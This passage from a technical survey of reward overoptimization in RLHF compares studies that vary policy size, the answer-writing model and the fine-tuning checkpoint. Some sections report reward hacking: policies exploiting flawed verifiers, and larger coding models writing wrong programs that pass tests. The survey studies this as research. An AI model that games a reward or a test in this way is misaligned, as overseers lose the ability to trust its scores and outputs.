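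The evidence for the shift under the thinking judge is weaker than it looks from the four rows. A maximum near the end of the recorded steps may not be a peak, since the rating might have kept rising, so only two policies have a known peak. Each size also had only one run, and the ratings are noisy. Late in the 4-billion-parameter run, the gold rating fell from 577 to 501 in ten steps. Noise like that could move a peak by several snapshots. It is less likely to explain the gap between step 130 and step 320, but a second run at each size would help test this.

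The smooth progress under the answer-only judge may also be misleading, because the gold judge is itself an answer-only Qwen3 model and a proxy of the same kind may share its errors. If both overrate the same stories, the gold rating keeps rising after the stories start getting worse, which hides the peak. Raychev and colleagues raise a similar concern. They had a larger Qwen3 model compare the best stories from 4-billion-parameter policies trained with each kind of judge, and it chose the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. In one of those answer-only runs, 94% of the stories at the gold peak opened with the same line.

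They suggest that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, which would explain the shift, but add that the curves don't identify a mechanism.

### Larger policies that hold out longer

The opposite result comes from Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, who studied methods that have no separate reward model. These methods train on a fixed set of preference pairs by minimizing

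g( b log( π(y₁)/π₀(y₁) ) − b log( π(y₂)/π₀(y₂) ) ),

where y₁ is the preferred answer, y₂ is the other one and b sets how strongly training holds the policy π near the starting policy π₀. DPO uses g(x) = −log σ(x), which gives exactly the loss for training a reward model, with b log(π/π₀) in place of the reward. In effect, the policy is its own proxy. The other two methods they tested, IPO and SLiC, replace g with a squared loss and a hinge loss.

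They used Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, first fine-tuned to summarize Reddit posts. They did one run for every combination of the three sizes, the three losses and seven values of b. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's summaries with human-written ones on 256 prompts, and the win rate served as the gold reward. With that many prompts, sampling error alone is about three percentage points. Each point on their main curves is the end of a separate run with its own b, so the curves compare runs that moved different distances from the starting model and don't follow a single run through training.

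Win rate rose and then fell with KL for all three losses. The 1-billion-parameter model did worst. It moved much further from its starting point than the others at the same values of b, and it showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization, and showed little or none with IPO.

The policy is also the proxy here, so a 6.9-billion-parameter policy comes with a 6.9-billion-parameter proxy. In the founding study, larger proxies gave better curves even when the policy stayed the same. The later peak at larger sizes could therefore come entirely from the proxy.

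Rafailov and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in each model's log(π/π₀) was explained by answer length. Length explained considerably more in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the other two, and more in runs that stayed close to the starting policy. The researchers suggest that a model with limited capacity depends on simple features of the data, which may stop being reliable on new answers.

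However, the 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate still rose and then fell when a length penalty was added to its training, and the overoptimization may even have got worse. At low KL, the model trained with the penalty did worse than the one trained without it. So a bias toward length may help to explain why small models do badly, but it isn't the only cause of the peak.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed a way to reduce overoptimization and tested it on several sizes of policy. Their ordinary runs, without the new method, make a partial size sweep. They used Dr.GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The win rates are against human-written summaries:

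| Policy | Proxy | Gold judge | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 1B | Skywork 8B | 15.7% | 21.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2.8B | GPT-4.1 Nano | 25.2% | 63.6% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1B | GPT-4.1 Nano | 46.4% | 87.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | Skywork 8B | 27.3% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3B | GPT-4.1 Nano | 35.6% | 89.9% |

Within each family, larger policies end with far higher win rates. But nearly everything else changes with policy size too, including the size of the KL penalty. The final win rate also doesn't show where the peak was. The smallest policy reached 55.8% during training before it fell to 21.0%.

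A further experiment suggests that the proxy explains much of the difference. Ono and colleagues gave the 1-billion-parameter proxy five times as many preference pairs and retuned the KL penalty. The 1-billion-parameter policy then finished at 63.3%, level with the 2.8-billion-parameter policy in the table. Improving the proxy alone helped about as much as enlarging both the policy and the proxy. The change of gold judge seems to matter less. When GPT-4.1 Nano rated the finished 1-billion-parameter policy from the table, the policy's win rate was 28.6% instead of 21.0%.

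The 6.9-billion-parameter run is the most interesting, because memory limits forced Ono and colleagues to pair it with a 1-billion-parameter proxy. The policy was nearly seven times the size of its proxy, yet it finished more than 40 points above its start. That counts against the idea that training a large policy against a small proxy quickly ruins the policy. However, this is a single run, and its proxy learned from a different gold judge's labels than the smallest policy's proxy.

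In the same study, optimization made both sizes of Qwen2.5 policy worse on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy fell from 37.8% to 26.9%, and the 3-billion-parameter policy fell from 47.9% to 42.3%. The larger policy lost less, but it again had a larger proxy and a different gold judge.

### Policies of up to 32 billion parameters

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison at larger sizes. It reports runs on medical prompts with Qwen2.5 policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each prompt came with a list of criteria, and the same verifier model, GPT-4o-mini, decided which ones an answer met in every run. A separate reference panel supplied the gold reward.

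All three policies reached similar proxy rewards, but the larger ones earned higher gold rewards. As training went on, the verifier began to mark criteria as met when the panel judged that they weren't. The share of these mistakes among newly credited criteria grew at a similar rate for all three sizes. This resembles the founding study's result, in which the larger policy earned a higher gold reward but had about the same gap between proxy and gold rewards.

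It doesn't show that the peaks coincided, and they would be hard to locate because gold reward fell so little after them. The checkpoint with the best proxy reward came from the end of training, and its gold reward was only 0.45% to 1.81% lower than that of the checkpoint with the highest gold reward.

Two other studies measured how often policies exploit a flawed reward and found opposite trends with model size. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that exploitation becomes less common as the policy grows, though it remained at 11.9% at 32 billion parameters even with an improved reward. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a coding environment where exploitation appears only above a certain model size, at a rate of 0.48 with 7 billion parameters and 0.65 with 14 billion.

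Both results are rates of a behaviour, so they don't show where a curve peaks. But they make it doubtful that size affects overoptimization the same way in every case. A weak model may exploit a reward because it can't do the task, in which case making it larger helps. Other exploits take skill, such as working out which wrong program will pass a set of tests, and a larger model is better at those.

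### KL against training steps

Proxy reward increases more than gold reward in both small and large models, but the location of the gold reward peak differs with model size. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the pattern of overoptimization "remarkably consistent" across model sizes, which is a fair description only of its general shape.

| Study | Policy sizes | Does the proxy grow with the policy? | Effect of a larger policy |
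|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2B, 6B | Apparently not | Peak at almost the same KL |
| Raychev and colleagues, thinking judge | 0.6B to 8B | No | Peak at an earlier step |
| Rafailov and colleagues | 1B to 6.9B | Yes, it is the policy | Less overoptimization at a given KL |
| Ono and colleagues | 1B to 6.9B | Yes, except at 6.9B | Higher final win rate |

Larger policies overoptimize later mainly in the studies that also scale up the proxy. This explains much of the apparent conflict, but not the disagreement between the first two rows, where the proxy's size stayed fixed.

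Gao and colleagues located their peaks in KL, while Raychev and colleagues located theirs in training steps, but putting Gao's PPO results on an axis of steps makes the two studies disagree more. If larger policies covered more KL per step, they could peak at the same KL as smaller ones but at an earlier step, which would reconcile the results. In Gao's PPO runs, however, the larger policy covered less KL per step, so measuring in steps moves its peak later relative to the smaller policy's.

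They could still both be right if KL grows differently in online DPO. Suppose the two policies peaked at the same KL, the 4-billion-parameter one at step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter one at step 130. If KL grows in proportion to the number of steps, the larger policy would have accumulated it about 2.5 times as fast. If KL grows with the square of the number of steps, as it roughly did in Gao's runs without a penalty, the larger policy would have had about six times the smaller one's KL at any given step. Either is possible, since the two studies used different algorithms, models and tasks.

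The published data can't show whether the peaks line up. Raychev and colleagues released KL values for these runs, but they can no longer fully reconstruct how they processed them. Some of the values are negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence. The values are too unreliable to support conclusions about KL, and Raychev and colleagues draw none from them. Repeating the sweep with properly recorded KL would answer the question.

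### Explanations that remain open

Larger policies may just learn faster. An 8-billion-parameter policy would then go through the same stages as a smaller one in fewer steps, and its early peak would not be evidence of greater exploitation. The toy model gives a way to check this, because all its policies peak at the same proxy reward, however quickly they reach it. If the larger policy peaked at a lower proxy reward, faster learning alone couldn't explain the early peak.

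A second possibility is that larger policies find different exploits. This fits the coding result, where exploitation increased with size. It would also explain why Raychev and colleagues saw the shift with one judge and not the other, if the thinking judge had weaknesses that only a capable policy could exploit. But nobody has compared the stories from the 4- and 8-billion-parameter policies just after their peaks to see whether they have the same flaws.

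In Gao's experiment, a higher start and a narrower spread of proxy rewards may have offset each other, as they can in the toy model. None of the size sweeps reports the spread, but testing this possibility would require only a large sample of answers from each starting policy and the proxy's scores for them.

The differences may also have little to do with size, because models in the same family can differ in training as well as in number of parameters. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that their sweep doesn't separate the two. Gao's GPT-3 models shared a fine-tuning recipe, whereas the Qwen3 models had already been through their developer's own post-training.

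Measuring how accurate the proxy is on each policy's answers may not settle which of these explanations is right, because falling accuracy isn't always a sign of exploitation. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) show in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* that a verifier can appear to get worse merely because the policy has improved. This caveat applies to Ono and colleagues' comparison of their 1- and 2.8-billion-parameter pairs, which found that the smaller proxy lost accuracy much faster during training.

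Their argument concerns tasks where an answer must satisfy two conditions, such as having the right format and being correct. Suppose a verifier checks only the format, and a researcher measures how well its scores separate successful answers from failures. The measure is AUC, the chance that a random success outscores a random failure, counting ties as half. If q is the share of failures that already have the right format, then even a perfect format checker has an AUC of only

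1 − q/2.

The checker gives those failures the same score as successes. As the policy learns the format, q approaches 1 and the AUC falls towards 0.5, which is chance. In an experiment with school arithmetic, Cieślak and Łubiński calculated that a perfect checker's AUC would fall from 0.92 to 0.52 after training, although the checker hadn't changed.

In Ono's 1-billion-parameter runs, the gold reward fell along with the proxy's accuracy, so improvement by the policy can't fully explain the drop in accuracy. Such improvement could still make a comparison of policy sizes misleading. A larger policy may learn to meet the easy requirements sooner, leaving only failures that are hard to detect. The proxy would then look less accurate on the larger policy's answers, even if that policy exploited it no more than a smaller one did.

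## Studies that change which model writes the candidate answers

Size sweeps are hard to interpret partly because every run trains a policy, and policies learn at different speeds. Best-of-n sampling avoids this problem because it doesn't update the weights. Researchers can collect answers from two models, score both sets with the same proxy and the same gold judge, and compare the curves, so only the source model, which writes the candidate answers, has to change.

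### One pool, many values of n

These comparisons can use the pool estimate described earlier, which averages the winner's gold reward over every subset of size n from one pool of N scored answers.

Suppose a model writes five answers to a question, and the third and fourth in the proxy's ranking are correct. The table gives the share of subsets that each answer wins.

| Proxy rank | Correct? | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 |
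|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | No | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | No | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Yes | 20% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | Yes | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | No | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| **Accuracy** | | **40%** | **50%** | **40%** | **20%** | **0%** |

There are ten ways to pick three answers from five. The top-ranked answer wins all six subsets that contain it. The second-ranked answer wins the three that contain it but not the top one, and the third-ranked answer wins only the subset made up of the bottom three. The second- and third-ranked answers are the correct ones, so a correct answer wins 40% of the time. Five answers are enough to produce a full overoptimization curve, which peaks here at n = 2.

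The estimate is unbiased, so its average over many pools equals the true best-of-n result. But a single pool gives a poor estimate when n is close to N. In a pool of five answers, there is only one subset at n = 5, so the result depends on one answer. A pool of 8,192 answers divides into 128 separate groups of 64, but only two of 4,096. The right-hand end of the curve, where a downturn would appear, is therefore the least certain part. It also looks smoother than it should, because neighbouring values of n reuse the same answers. One bad answer with an extremely high proxy score will pull down every point at large n. Averaging over many prompts is the main protection against this.

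The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling depends only on n, so curves for two source models can share a horizontal axis, though each curve shows distance from its own starting policy.

### Four source models on five benchmarks

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations, with answers from four source models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku). Each model wrote 32 answers per prompt, enough to reach 2.5 nats. The prompts come from tests of general knowledge, mathematics, graduate-level science, coding and instruction following, and the gold reward is an automatic check of whether the answer is correct. The team scored the answers with 14 proxies and published the peak accuracy and the accuracy at n = 32 for every pairing of proxy and source model.

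Those scores give the following averages. AUC, as before, is the chance that a correct answer outscores a wrong one.

| Source model | Average fall from peak to n = 32 (points) | Fall when the proxy favours length (points) | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.3 | 4.5 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.3 | 13.1 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.3 | 12.9 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.1 | 11.2 | 0.57 |

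The average fall is nearly twice as large on Haiku's answers as on Gemma's. The proxies are also worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones on the two pools with the larger falls. Frick and colleagues expected a strong model such as GPT-4o-mini to be harder to judge because its mistakes would be less obvious. The proxies' AUC is low on GPT-4o-mini's answers, as expected, but it is just as low on Haiku's, so the strength of the source model can't be the whole explanation.

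The third column shows NaiveVerbosityModel, a baseline that favours longer answers. It has no training data, so its results can't depend on whether the source model's answers resemble that data. Its fall still ranges from 4.5 to 13.1 points. The relation between length and correctness evidently differs between pools, and that alone can change a curve. Leaving this baseline out of the averages makes the falls slightly smaller but doesn't change the order of the source models.

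The source model also changes which proxy looks best. At n = 32, InternLM2-7B-Reward ranks third of the 14 on Llama's answers and tenth on Haiku's, while Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B ranks tenth on Llama's and second on Haiku's. A reward model chosen using one source model's answers could therefore be mediocre on another's.

However, the prompts change along with the source model. Frick and colleagues drew prompts separately for each source model and mostly dropped those that the model got right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time, so the prompts kept for a stronger model are harder. The filter also brings the models' starting accuracies closer together. The length baseline's peaks are all between 45% and 55%, and a curve's peak can't be lower than its start, so no source model started above 55%. The comparison therefore largely removes the advantage of a better starting policy, which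 is what the coverage bound is about.

The falls are also small relative to the noise. With about 128 prompts per benchmark, the sampling error on the five-benchmark average accuracy at n = 32 is roughly two points. Because the peak is the highest point on a noisy curve, it will usually be a little above the end even if the true curve is flat. The published averages don't include the value of n at each peak, but the team released all 81,760 answers with their correctness labels, so anyone could compute the peaks from prompts that more than one source model answered.

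Another problem with the coding pools was that some models wrote almost the same program 32 times. When the answers in a pool are identical, the curve is flat regardless of the proxy, and the usual KL formula overstates how far selection has moved the policy. Frick and colleagues fixed this by asking the models to add comments explaining each part of the code, which made the answers longer and more varied. The added instruction also changed the starting policy without changing the models' weights.

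### A strong source model leaves less to gain

In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) kept the differences in starting accuracy among four small models. They drew up to 200 answers per problem from each model on problems from GSM8K, the school arithmetic test. Each selection rule scored answers by their average log-probability per token under one of the four models or a combination of them. The researchers fitted the weights of the main combination on 200 problems and tested it on the other 1,119.

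| Source model | Accuracy of a single answer | Weight on Phi-3.5-mini's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 33.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 17.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 8.8 |

When Phi-3.5-mini wrote the answers, every selection rule improved results only slightly, and all finished within a few percentage points of each other. The larger policy in the original study showed the same pattern, but less strongly.

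One reason for the missing gain is the accuracy ceiling. A model that is right 81.5% of the time can gain at most 18.5 points, while Gemma can gain 56. The fitted weights suggest a second reason, which is that no stronger model was available to judge Phi-3.5-mini's answers. For the two weakest source models, nearly all the useful information came from Phi-3.5-mini's score, and Gemma's own score got a weight of about zero. Using a fifth, stronger model as the judge would show how much of the missing gain was due to the ceiling.

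These selection rules score answers by their likelihood under a language model. A trained reward model can give high scores to stranger answers, so the test is better evidence about the height of a curve than about where it starts to fall.

### Two source models and 1,024 answers

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, followed the curve further, to 5.9 nats, by sampling 1,024 answers to each of 500 problems from the MATH test. They sampled from two models, the mathematics specialist MetaMATH-Mistral-7B and the general-purpose Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and scored the answers with 14 publicly available reward models. Scoring one source model's answers takes more than half a million evaluations per reward model.

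To reduce each pair of curves to a number, they fitted the founding study's best-of-n formula to the gold reward and to the proxy reward, and defined the degree of overoptimization as

γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the gold curve).

A γ of zero means that the curves coincide. They computed γ with two gold judges, a strong reward model and plain correctness.

But γ measures the gap between the curves, which can widen even if the gold curve never peaks. The earlier hypothetical gold curve, d(0.8 − 0.2d), peaks at 4 nats. With a proxy curve that rises as 0.8d, γ is 0.68 up to 1,024 answers. If the gold curve is 0.4d instead, γ increases to 1, even though the gold curve keeps rising and more optimization never does any harm. A difference in γ between source models therefore needn't mean that the peak has moved.

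A reward model's γ depends partly on which model writes the answers. Kim and colleagues built 16 small test sets for reward models and measured how well the scores on each one predicted γ. With correctness as the gold judge, 15 of the 16 predicted γ less well for Llama's answers than for MetaMATH-Mistral's. Every test set would have predicted both equally well if the reward models had the same γ on both models' answers. The best test set explained 94% of the variation in γ for MetaMATH-Mistral and 84% for Llama.

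Some of that difference may reflect formatting, if solution steps were harder to identify in some pools than in others. Several of the 14 reward models score a solution step by step. MetaMATH-Mistral marks where each step ends, but Llama's output is harder to control, and Kim and colleagues dropped step-level reward models from their Llama training runs for that reason.

### A careful study with one source model

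Aouad and colleagues ran the most thorough of these pool experiments, and their set-up shows what a proper swap of the answer-writing model would take. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 user prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The researchers paired the answers without regard to quality, using each answer once, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model marked the better answer in each pair. This produced 300,000 comparisons for training proxies.

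For testing, the same model wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, over a million in total. It sampled at temperature 1 with no restriction on unlikely tokens, and each answer could be at most 1,024 tokens long.

The researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, plotted the best-of-n curve for each, and recorded its highest point. Then they changed one thing at a time:

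| What they changed | How | Variance in peak gold reward that √(log M) explains |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the proxy | 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters | 99.2%, 98.9%, 97.2% |
| Noise in the labels (0.6B proxy) | About a third of the labels flipped | 95.1% |
| Optimizer (0.6B proxy) | Exponential tilting instead of best-of-n | 99.1% |

Here M is the number of training comparisons. Increasing M meant adding prompts, so the proxies with more data were also trained on a wider range of topics.

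Exponential tilting, the ideal KL-regularized optimization from the theory, is easy to simulate by reweighting the answers in a pool. The gold reward is then a weighted average over the pool, and the weights determine the KL divergence exactly. With 8,192 answers, the divergence can't exceed log 8,192, or 9.0 nats. One pool can therefore supply curves for two optimizers without any policy training.

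Aouad and colleagues show that the growth law holds with a different proxy, noisier labels and another optimizer, but they tested it only on answers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The gold reward distribution could well have a different shape for another model. For four example prompts, the skewness of the gold scores was between −0.75 and −0.22, compared with zero for a normal distribution, because the model produced more unusually bad answers than unusually good ones.

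Adding a second source model would require generating another million test answers and scoring each with the 70-billion-parameter judge. The existing proxies could be reused, but they were trained only on Qwen's answers. If the peak moved, the cause could be either the new source model itself or the proxies' lack of training on its answers.

### A proxy trained on another model's answers

Swapping the source model changes how good the answers are and how often each kind of mistake occurs. It can also change how closely the answers resemble the proxy's training data. This can make it unclear which change caused a difference in overoptimization, and the founding study's comparison of two policies may have the same problem.

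To separate the two effects, a researcher would train one proxy on answers from model A and another on answers from model B, then test both proxies on both pools, which gives four curves. Suppose the A-trained proxy peaks at n = 200 on A's answers and n = 50 on B's. If the B-trained proxy peaks at 200 on B's answers and 50 on A's, the cause is the mismatch between the answers a proxy was trained on and the answers it scores. If the B-trained proxy also peaks at 50 on B's answers, the cause is something about B's answers themselves.

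None of the pool studies has this design. Aouad and colleagues avoided mismatch by using one model throughout. Frick and colleagues and Kim and colleagues used reward models that other groups had already trained on various data, so their comparisons contain an unknown amount of mismatch. Some reward models are named after the language model they were built from, but being built from the same family as the model that writes the answers doesn't seem to help. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranks eleventh of 14 on Gemma's answers and fifth on Haiku's. Mismatch depends on the text in the training data, and a reward model built from Gemma may have been trained on other models' answers.

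There is indirect evidence that a reward model's accuracy on one model's mistakes is a poor guide to its accuracy on another's. In some of their test sets, Kim and colleagues kept the correct answers the same and changed which model wrote the wrong ones. They then checked how well each version predicted γ, measured by correctness on MetaMATH-Mistral's pool:

| Who wrote the wrong answers | Variation in γ explained |
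|---|---|
| GPT-4 without preference training | 18% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 50% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 68% |
| A random choice among many models | 82% |

Length accounts for some of this. The GPT-4 model wrote much longer answers than the correct solutions, so a reward model could do well or badly on that test set just by scoring shorter or longer answers higher. But the mixture also beat the two ordinary chat models, and the researchers conclude that a test set should include answers from many models.

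Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, blame unfamiliar answers more directly. They sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and selected among them with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project:

| Benchmark | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% |

They attribute the falls to answers outside the reward model's training distribution. As a remedy, they trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, so that a large prediction error would indicate an unusual answer. They then subtracted a penalty based on this error from the proxy reward. On GSM8K, accuracy at n = 512 rose to 81.1%, so unusual answers had evidently caused much of the fall. In one case, the top-ranked answer out of a thousand was long,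 wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th.

This is good evidence for drift but weak evidence about mismatch. Yu and colleagues trained the network using Llama's own answers as a stand-in for the reward model's training data, so "unusual" means unusual for Llama. If Llama's ordinary answers were already unlike the reward model's training data, the network would still treat them as familiar.

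The fall in the BigBench-Hard score from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7% may overstate the loss in reasoning. Many of the questions are multiple choice, and guessing would probably score higher than even the peak, so some answers must have failed because the checker couldn't find a final answer in the expected format. If the proxy favours long, loosely formatted answers, these failures would become more common as n grows.

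### Whether pool results carry over to training

A pool can only contain answers the source model already writes, but training can make new kinds of answer common. Two of these studies also trained policies, which gives some idea of how much results from a pool can predict about training.

Kim and colleagues trained MetaMATH-Mistral with PPO against ten of their reward models. The value of γ from the pool explained more than 70% of the variation in the trained policies' accuracy. That is a strong relationship for a measurement that requires no training, but ten reward models is a small sample.

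Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. The policy wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model picked the preferred ones. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 blind votes on the resulting models. Four of the nine trained policies scored slightly below the original model, by margins within the error bars.

Across the nine reward models, accuracy at n = 32 correlated only weakly with the Arena ratings, with rank correlations of 0.39 on Haiku's pool, 0.25 on Llama-3-8B's, 0.23 on Gemma's and 0.12 on GPT-4o-mini's. Llama-3-8B is the most closely related to the trained policy, but accuracy on its pool predicted the ratings no better than accuracy on Haiku's. With only nine reward models, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

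Much of the contrast between the two studies probably comes from their different gold judges. Kim and colleagues measured mathematical accuracy both in the pool and after training. Frick and colleagues measured correctness in the pool but human preference after training, and people don't always prefer the correct answer. DPO on a fixed set of answers also gives the policy less opportunity than PPO to exploit the reward model, because the reward model never scores what the policy writes later in training.

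## Training runs that change the fine-tuned checkpoint

Reinforcement learning starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights. Two checkpoints of the same model can be very different starting policies, because researchers may have fine-tuned them on different example answers, fine-tuned one for longer on the same answers, or already optimized one against a reward model.

Changing the example answers used for fine-tuning mostly changes the model's style, such as how long its answers are and how often it declines to answer, and therefore changes which of the proxy's mistakes come up.

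Fine-tuning for longer on the same answers tends to raise the model's average score and make its answers more alike. In the earlier toy model, these two changes move the peak in opposite directions. Suppose longer fine-tuning raises the reference policy's mean proxy reward from 0 to 0.5 and shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.7. The peak moves only from 2 to 2.3 nats, but the gain in gold reward at the peak drops from 1 to 0.56. So a smaller gain from reinforcement learning is not evidence that the peak has moved.

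A checkpoint that has already been through reward optimization produces outputs with a high average score, little variety, and a style shaped partly by the old proxy's mistakes. If its gold reward is already past its peak, further optimization against the same proxy lowers it from the first step.

No published study appears to have varied the SFT data or number of epochs and plotted gold reward against KL for each resulting checkpoint. The evidence on fine-tuning comes from comparing performance before and after reinforcement learning, often with a correctness check as the reward. Full curves exist only for checkpoints that had already been optimized.

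### More or less fine-tuning on the same answers

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models on mathematics, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning. When they repeated the same SFT examples, Mistral-NeMo-12B's accuracy before reinforcement learning kept rising for up to four epochs, but its accuracy after reinforcement learning stopped improving beyond two. For a Qwen3 model, more SFT raised accuracy before reinforcement learning and lowered it afterwards. Across their Llama3-8B runs, accuracy before reinforcement learning explained only 43% of the variation in accuracy afterwards.

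The share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts was a better predictor. This measure is close to coverage in best-of-n theory.

Other studies also find that reinforcement learning helps less after long fine-tuning. *EvoLM* (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples for 1 to 32 epochs. Performance levelled off at about eight epochs on familiar kinds of problem and peaked at two to four on unfamiliar ones. The most heavily fine-tuned checkpoints gained less from reinforcement learning. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), which trained agents to navigate screens, the checkpoint with one epoch of supervised fine-tuning began reinforcement learning with a lower reward than those with more, but it learned faster and finished with the highest reward.

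But too little fine-tuning can be worse. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compares checkpoints after 1,000 to 4,000 steps of SFT. Reinforcement learning generalized poorly from the earliest checkpoint and gave the best results from around 3,000 steps. In the tool-use experiments of *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model without SFT soon earned almost no reward, whereas a fine-tuned copy learned the task quickly. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that SFT needs to be thorough when it is the only training, but that early checkpoints can be better starting points for reinforcement learning.

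In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) ran the densest sweep. Their main task was a card game in which the model combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in a second test. As SFT continued, accuracy under the training rule kept rising, while accuracy under the changed rule peaked early and then fell.

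They then ran PPO from checkpoints between 0 and 1,600. PPO recovered some of the lost accuracy under the changed rule, but only from checkpoints between 420 and 1,200, where the model already solved roughly 40% to 80% of the training problems. It rarely beat the best SFT checkpoint.

Learning from a correctness reward requires both right and wrong answers. If an algorithm such as Dr.GRPO compares eight answers to each prompt and the policy is right 1% of the time, 92% of the groups contain no correct answer, so the policy learns nothing from them. The same share is wasted when the policy is right 99% of the time, because those groups contain no wrong answer. Too little or too much SFT can therefore stall learning.

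A learned reward model almost never gives eight answers exactly the same score, so training continues even when the answers hardly differ in quality. Those score differences may be mostly error. A heavily fine-tuned checkpoint that would stall under a correctness check might therefore overoptimize under a learned reward model, which limits how far these results apply to such models.

The variety of a checkpoint's outputs seems to matter separately from the amount of training. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proposes a form of SFT that keeps the model's entropy high, meaning it spreads probability over more possible tokens. During reinforcement learning, checkpoints trained this way improved slowly at first but eventually overtook those from standard SFT.

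The card game comes closest to a proxy-and-gold experiment, with the training rule as the proxy and the changed rule as the gold judge. But Jin and colleagues mainly report each checkpoint's accuracy before and after PPO, which can't show whether accuracy peaked during PPO.

### Different example answers, or none

The choice of SFT data can change a model's behaviour a lot. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B for customer support on several datasets. One consisted of human operators' replies, rewritten to remove unsupported claims, and the others came from a teacher model, GPT-5.5.

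| SFT data | Replied with an answer | Answers flagged for hallucination | Addressed the customer's need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's conversations | 70.5% | 19.5% | 78.3% |
| The same, without flagged answers | 60.2% | 13.6% | 80.4% |
| Rewritten operator replies | 74.6% | 23.7% | 55.2% |

Filtering out the teacher's hallucinations made the model more accurate but more likely to end the conversation without answering. A proxy would score a different mix of replies from each checkpoint.

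Kang and colleagues found that training on the shortest solutions raised accuracy faster than training on a random selection, but led to lower accuracy after reinforcement learning.

Stoianov's team also compared the filtered checkpoint with the off-the-shelf model as starts for reinforcement learning, using the same reward:

| Start | Stage | Replied with an answer | Answers flagged for hallucination | Addressed the customer's need |
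|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off the shelf | Before | 72.3% | 68.6% | 89.0% |
| Off the shelf | After | 88.9% | 8.6% | 71.5% |
| Filtered SFT | Before | 60.2% | 13.6% | 80.4% |
| Filtered SFT | After | 77.0% | 9.4% | 74.2% |

The hallucination rates began 55 points apart and ended within one point of each other. The answer rates both rose by about 17 points, so the 12-point gap between them remained. This difference between the starting policies may have persisted because the reward penalized unsupported claims heavily but had a less direct effect on whether the policy answered.

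Both policies got worse at addressing the customer's need, and the one that started from the off-the-shelf model declined more. This resembles overoptimization, but the reward included a score for meeting the customer's need, so that measure isn't an independent gold judge. Stoianov and colleagues tested several agents on live customers, but not the one trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning.

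Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, compared starts on a different task, turning written descriptions into business process diagrams. The reward combined scores for following the notation's rules, for readability and for matching a reference diagram. With equal weights on all three, Llama 3.1 8B without task-specific SFT settled on poor output that broke many of the rules. The same comparison looks different under other versions of the reward:

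| Reward | Rule score with SFT (valid diagrams out of 105) | Rule score without SFT (valid diagrams out of 105) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.926 (102) | 0.664 (88) |
| Equal weights, separate implementation | 0.869 (101) | 0.839 (39) |
| Extra weight on rules | 0.662 (82) | 0.769 (26) |
| Extra weight on matching the reference | 0.801 (38) | 0.867 (93) |

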